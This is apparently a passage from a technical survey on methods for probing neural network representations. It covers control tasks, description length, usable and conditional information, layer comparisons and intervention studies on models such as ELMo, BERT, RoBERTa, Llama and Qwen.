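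Comparing probes by selectivity takes more data, because each score combines two accuracies, both of which have errors. Zhu and colleagues show that the limit on the error doubles, so the formula requires four times as many training examples for the same gap. McNemar's test does not apply directly, since it needs paired answers to a single task. A researcher can instead resample the test sentences many times and recalculate the difference in selectivity each time. For part-of-speech tagging, resampling whole sentences is better than resampling single words, because words in the same sentence are not independent.

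## Choosing a control and interpreting the result

With enough data, a researcher can show that one probe scores higher than another, but what the difference means depends on why they are probing. Zhu and Rudzicz judge both controls by how well they measure the information in a representation. Researchers who probe for other reasons need other comparisons.

| Question | Compare | Report | Conclusion allowed |
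|---|---|---|---|
| Is the information present? | The best probe's loss on new sentences with the entropy of the labels | The difference in bits | The vectors contain at least this much |
| How easy is it to extract? | Real labels with control labels, or trained with untrained vectors | Description length, or the loss and the kind of probe allowed | This kind of probe learns the labels more easily from these vectors |
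| What does the representation add to a baseline? | A probe given both with a probe given the baseline alone | The difference in loss | The representation offers this kind of probe something the baseline doesn't |
| Which layer is better? | Every layer on one measure fixed in advance | Each layer's score over several seeds | One layer is better on that measure |
| Does the network use the information? | The network's output before and after a change to its vectors | The effect, next to that of a comparable change | Changing the vectors in this way changes the output |

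### Is the information present?

Measuring how much information a representation contains about a set of labels requires neither a control task nor a control function, because the entropy of the labels, H(T), minus the best probe's loss is a lower bound on that information. Using this bound, Pimentel and colleagues found that multilingual BERT's vectors account for at least 76% of the uncertainty about part-of-speech tags in each of their eleven languages, and at least 65% of the uncertainty about grammatical relations. A high loss doesn't show that the information is absent, because a better probe or more data might reveal it.

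Pimentel and colleagues also argue that the answer is known before anyone trains a probe. Their premise is that BERT never gives two tokens the same vector, unless they stand at the same position in the same sentence. There are only countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors, so a coincidence is vanishingly unlikely. If the premise holds, someone with unlimited computing power could work back from the vectors to the sentence, S. The data-processing inequality then applies twice:

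I(T;S) ≥ I(T;BERT(S)) ≥ I(T;BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T;S)

Turning the sentence into vectors can't add information about the tags, and neither can turning the vectors back into the sentence. Since this process ends with the original sentence, neither step can lose information about the tags either, so the vectors contain exactly as much of it as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a single token's vector, from which one could in principle recover the whole sentence.

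The premise ignores rounding, as they acknowledge. This probably doesn't matter, because even rounded vectors have far more possible values than there are sentences BERT can read. A more serious problem is that the result is so general. An untrained network would normally give every token its own vector too, so it would contain just as much information as a trained one. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives a more extreme example, in which a code that assigns an arbitrary whole number to each sentence has the same mutual information with any property as BERT's representation of that sentence.

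Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe would teach us only about language, not BERT, because the information gain would measure how much the rest of a sentence reveals about a word's tag, whichever network produced the vectors. Hewitt and colleagues conclude instead that mutual information is the wrong thing to estimate. On either view, BERT's vectors can differ from the raw sentence only in how easy the information is to extract.

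### How easy is it to extract?

Voita and Titov measure ease of extraction by data compression. Suppose that Alice and Bob both have the vectors, but only Alice has the tags, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. With a trained probe, the tags take as many bits as the probe's total loss on them. Bob also needs the probe to decode the message, so the description length is the number of bits for the tags plus the number for the probe. A probe that has memorised thousands of arbitrary facts takes more bits to send than one that has learned a simple rule.

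They calculate this total in two ways. In the variational code, Alice sends the probe's weights, but only as precisely as the task requires:

description length = KL(β‖α) + expected loss, summed over all tags

Here α is a probability distribution over the weights that Alice and Bob agree on before training, and β is the distribution after training. Training minimises the whole sum, so it removes units that take more bits to send than they save. In the online code, Alice never sends the weights. She sends the first 0.1% of the tags without a probe, and she and Bob then train identical probes on them. She uses her probe to encode the next batch, and they both retrain on everything sent so far. The amount of data roughly doubles each time. The total number of bits is small if the probe learns from few examples.

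These are the results for ELMo, with real tags first and Hewitt and Liang's control labels second:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational code (kilobits) | Online code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors without context) | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

On layer 0, the probe predicts the arbitrary control labels more accurately than the real tags, but the control labels take 64% more bits. On layer 1, the two accuracies differ by less than six points, while the control labels take 5.5 times as many bits. Averaged over the 950,000 words of training text, this is about 0.5 bits per word for the control labels and 0.09 for the real tags. Both probes started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Training on layer 1 reduced these to 55 and 35 units for the real tags, and to 272 and 260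 for the control labels.

Description length also separates trained from untrained networks. On another corpus, Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a version whose layers above the word vectors had random weights. Accuracy in predicting part-of-speech tags from layer 1 differed little (97.8% with the trained network and 95.7% with the random one), but the description length was 31% greater with the random network (273 kilobits against 209).

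Code lengths are comparable only when they are computed on the same labels and the same amount of data. They also depend on the starting size of the probe and, for the variational code, on α. A researcher should report all of these, along with how much of the total code length encodes the probe and how much encodes the labels.

Usable information, a theory that Xu and colleagues proposed in 2020, makes ease of extraction precise in another way. The researcher decides in advance which probes to allow, for example only linear ones. Hewitt and colleagues call this family V and define

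I_V(R→T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T|R)

H_V(T|R) is the lowest expected loss any probe in the family can reach with the representation, and H_V(T) is the lowest expected loss any probe in the family can reach without it. If the family contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

For example, suppose a vector consists of two independent random bits, and the label says whether they differ. The vector determines the label, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But no linear probe can do better than guessing, so the usable information for linear probes is zero. If the next layer adds a third number that records whether the two bits differ, the usable information rises to 1 bit. The layer's computation has made the label available to a linear probe without changing the mutual information.

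Measuring usable information removes part of Hewitt and Liang's dispute with Pimentel and colleagues. A linear probe gives a poor estimate of mutual information, as Pimentel and colleagues say, but it can give a good estimate of linearly usable information. The researcher should still choose the probe with the lowest loss on new data from within the chosen family of probes. The choice of family needs a justification from outside the experiment, such as a hypothesis that the network encodes part of speech linearly. Unlike the online code, usable information doesn't reflect how much training data a probe needs.

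### What does the representation add to a baseline?

The usual method is to train one probe on the representation and another on a baseline, such as context-free word vectors, and subtract the second score from the first. The difference can hide what the representation contributes. Suppose a label consists of two independent bits, the baseline reveals only the first, and the representation makes only the second usable. Each probe gains 1 bit of information about the label, so the difference is zero, even though the representation provides the bit that the baseline is missing.

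Hewitt and colleagues avoid this with conditional probing. They train one probe on the baseline and the representation joined together, and another on the baseline joined to a vector of zeros, which gives both probes the same shape. They then subtract:

score(baseline + representation) − score(baseline + zeros)

In the example, the first probe gains 2 bits and the second gains 1, so the representation gets credit for 1 bit.

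Pimentel and colleagues' information gain is a conditional quantity in theory, because their baseline is a function of the representation. In practice they subtract the scores of two separate probes, so estimates can fall below zero, as the one for Turkish does. A conditional probe takes both the word vector and BERT's vector as input. Its family includes probes that don't use BERT's vector, so the best probe in the family can't do worse than the baseline, although a trained probe still can if it overfits.

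Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes to apply both methods to RoBERTa, a twelve-layer successor to BERT. Subtracting separate scores suggested that information about part of speech fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already available from the word vectors fades, while the information missing from them lasts much deeper into the network. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning didn't change the pattern.

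### Which layer is better?

Five measures are available for the first and second layers of ELMo. They come from different experiments, so the comparison is within each row.

| Measure | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Better layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, linear probe (%) | 97.2 | 96.6 | 1 |
| Selectivity, linear probe | 26.0 | 31.4 | 2 |
| Description length (kilobits, lower is better) | 85 | 103 | 1 |
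| Bits beyond word vectors, separate scores | 0.20 | 0.16 | 1 |
| Bits beyond word vectors, conditional probing | 0.22 | 0.20 | 1 |

The second layer scores better only on selectivity, and only because control accuracy is 6.0 points lower there. A linear probe is worse at recognising individual words from the second layer, but no better at identifying parts of speech.

Conditional probing also tests Hewitt and Liang's suspicion that the first layer's advantage comes from word identity. When both probes receive the word vector, the first layer's lead shrinks from 0.04 to 0.02 bits. Word identity therefore seems to explain roughly half of the lead, although the figures are rounded too coarsely to give a precise share.

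Selectivity isn't always higher on the second layer either. When Hewitt and Liang used a bilinear probe to predict which word another word depends on, selectivity was 6.7 on the first layer and 6.2 on the second, although they write that the second layer has higher selectivity for every probe on both of their tasks.

Control accuracy is still a useful warning. A perceptron tagged 97.0% of words correctly from ELMo's second layer and 97.1% from an untrained network running on ELMo's word vectors. But its control accuracy was 88.2% on the second layer and 95.5% on the untrained network. The untrained network makes words much easier to recognise, so similar accuracy on the real tags doesn't mean that the two sets of vectors are equivalent or that training the layer had no effect. A researcher comparing layers should report control accuracy separately and rank the layers by a measure that includes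 the word vectors as a baseline.

### Does the network use the information?

Two networks can have identical lower layers even if only one network's upper layers use part of speech to predict the next word. The lower layers produce the same vectors in both, so every probe, control task and control function applied to those vectors gives the same result for both networks. Better controls can't show which network uses part of speech, because probing doesn't test what the rest of the network does with the vectors.

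Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues that shows the problem in practice. They trained networks on data in which some property had the same value in every example, so the property was useless for the task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the networks' vectors.

To test whether a network uses a property, a researcher can intervene by changing the vectors and observing the effect on the network's output. Belinkov reports two studies that did this. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a language model's vectors, and the model got better at matching verbs to their subjects. Elazar and colleagues repeatedly trained linear probes for a property and removed the directions those probes found from the vectors. Removing a property that was easy to probe for could make little difference to the model's predictions, so high probing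 accuracy is not a guide to the outcome of an intervention.

Interventions also need controls, because any large change to a vector may damage the output. The researcher should compare the intervention with a change of similar size that does not affect the property.

### From the 2020 result to current practice

In a 2021 survey, Belinkov reported Zhu and Rudzicz's result without mentioning the independence assumption or the weak correlations. *Probe with Participation Trophies* gives a more careful statement, limiting the equivalence to idealised random controls and to versions of the criteria measured in cross-entropy loss. Zhu co-wrote that paper, so its clarification is not an independent assessment.

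Belinkov also notes that control tasks suit properties of words, and that it is less clear how to build them for anything else. Two 2026 studies adapt them to other kinds of data. Both use the control only to interpret the score, not to choose their linear probe, so neither relies on the claim that the two criteria select similar probes.

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) took the vector at each token of the reasoning a language model writes before answering a question. They inserted each vector into a second run that prompted the model for only the answer. They labelled the vector "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" otherwise, and trained a linear probe to predict the label from the vector. Their score is the probability that the probe ranks a random recovering vector above a random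 failed one, so guessing gives 0.5. The average score over 25 tasks was 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

Vectors from early in the working recover the answer more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a vector's position. Mehrafarin and Konstas used two controls for this:

| Control | Llama | Qwen | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed random label for each position | 0.62 | 0.60 | That recognising positions and memorising a label for each explains the score |
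| Real labels shuffled among vectors at the same position | 0.55 | 0.53 | That the success rate of each position explains the score |

The first control works like Hewitt and Liang's control task but uses positions instead of word types. The second keeps each position's true success rate, while its shuffling breaks every other link between vector and label. The real probe's lead over the second control, 0.28 for Llama and 0.26 for Qwen, must therefore come from differences between vectors at the same position. Some of those differences may be uninteresting. The probe could be detecting which word a vector belongs to or how easy the question is, since shuffling breaks those links too.

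They also intervened just before the model gave its direct answer, turning its last vector towards the average of that question's recovering vectors and away from the average of its failed ones. Accuracy rose from 46% to 85% for Llama and from 52% to 86% for Qwen. Turning the vector towards the failed average instead cut accuracy to 9% and 16%. The comparison shows that the vector's direction strongly affects the answer. It doesn't show that the models follow such a direction unaided, and constructing the direction requires knowing the correct answer.

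Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026), in *Cosine Misleads*, examined a model that answers questions about images. After processing the image and before answering, the model generates a few extra vectors, which it is trained to match to the relevant part of the image. Zhang and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the answer, a letter from A to D, on 191 questions. In the standard version of the model, the probes were 32.5% accurate on the extra vector that the model feeds back into itself and 69.1% accurate on the later vector that produces the answer.

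As a control, Zhang and colleagues gave each question a fixed random letter and trained the probes again. This resembles Hewitt and Liang's control task, but there the same word types occur in both training and test data, whereas here each question occurs only once. Memorising the letters of the training questions doesn't help with new ones, so even a very large probe should score about 25%. The control can reveal a leak between training and test data, but not the probe's own capacity, which Zhang and colleagues intended it to show. Like the perfectly random control in Zhu and Rudzicz's appendix, it changes the ranking of probes only by chance.

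Simpler baselines are more informative here. The correct answer is A for 71 of the 191 questions, so always guessing A would score 37%, more than the probe on the extra vector. A probe on the averaged vectors of the question's words, which the model computes before it generates any extra vectors, scored 54.4%. Much of the 69.1% score was therefore already achievable at that stage.

To test whether the model uses the extra vectors, Zhang and colleagues replaced them with zeros, added noise to them, or swapped in vectors from another question. Across five versions of the model, none of these changes moved accuracy by more than 4.2 points, or eight questions. The model barely relies on the extra vectors for its answers.
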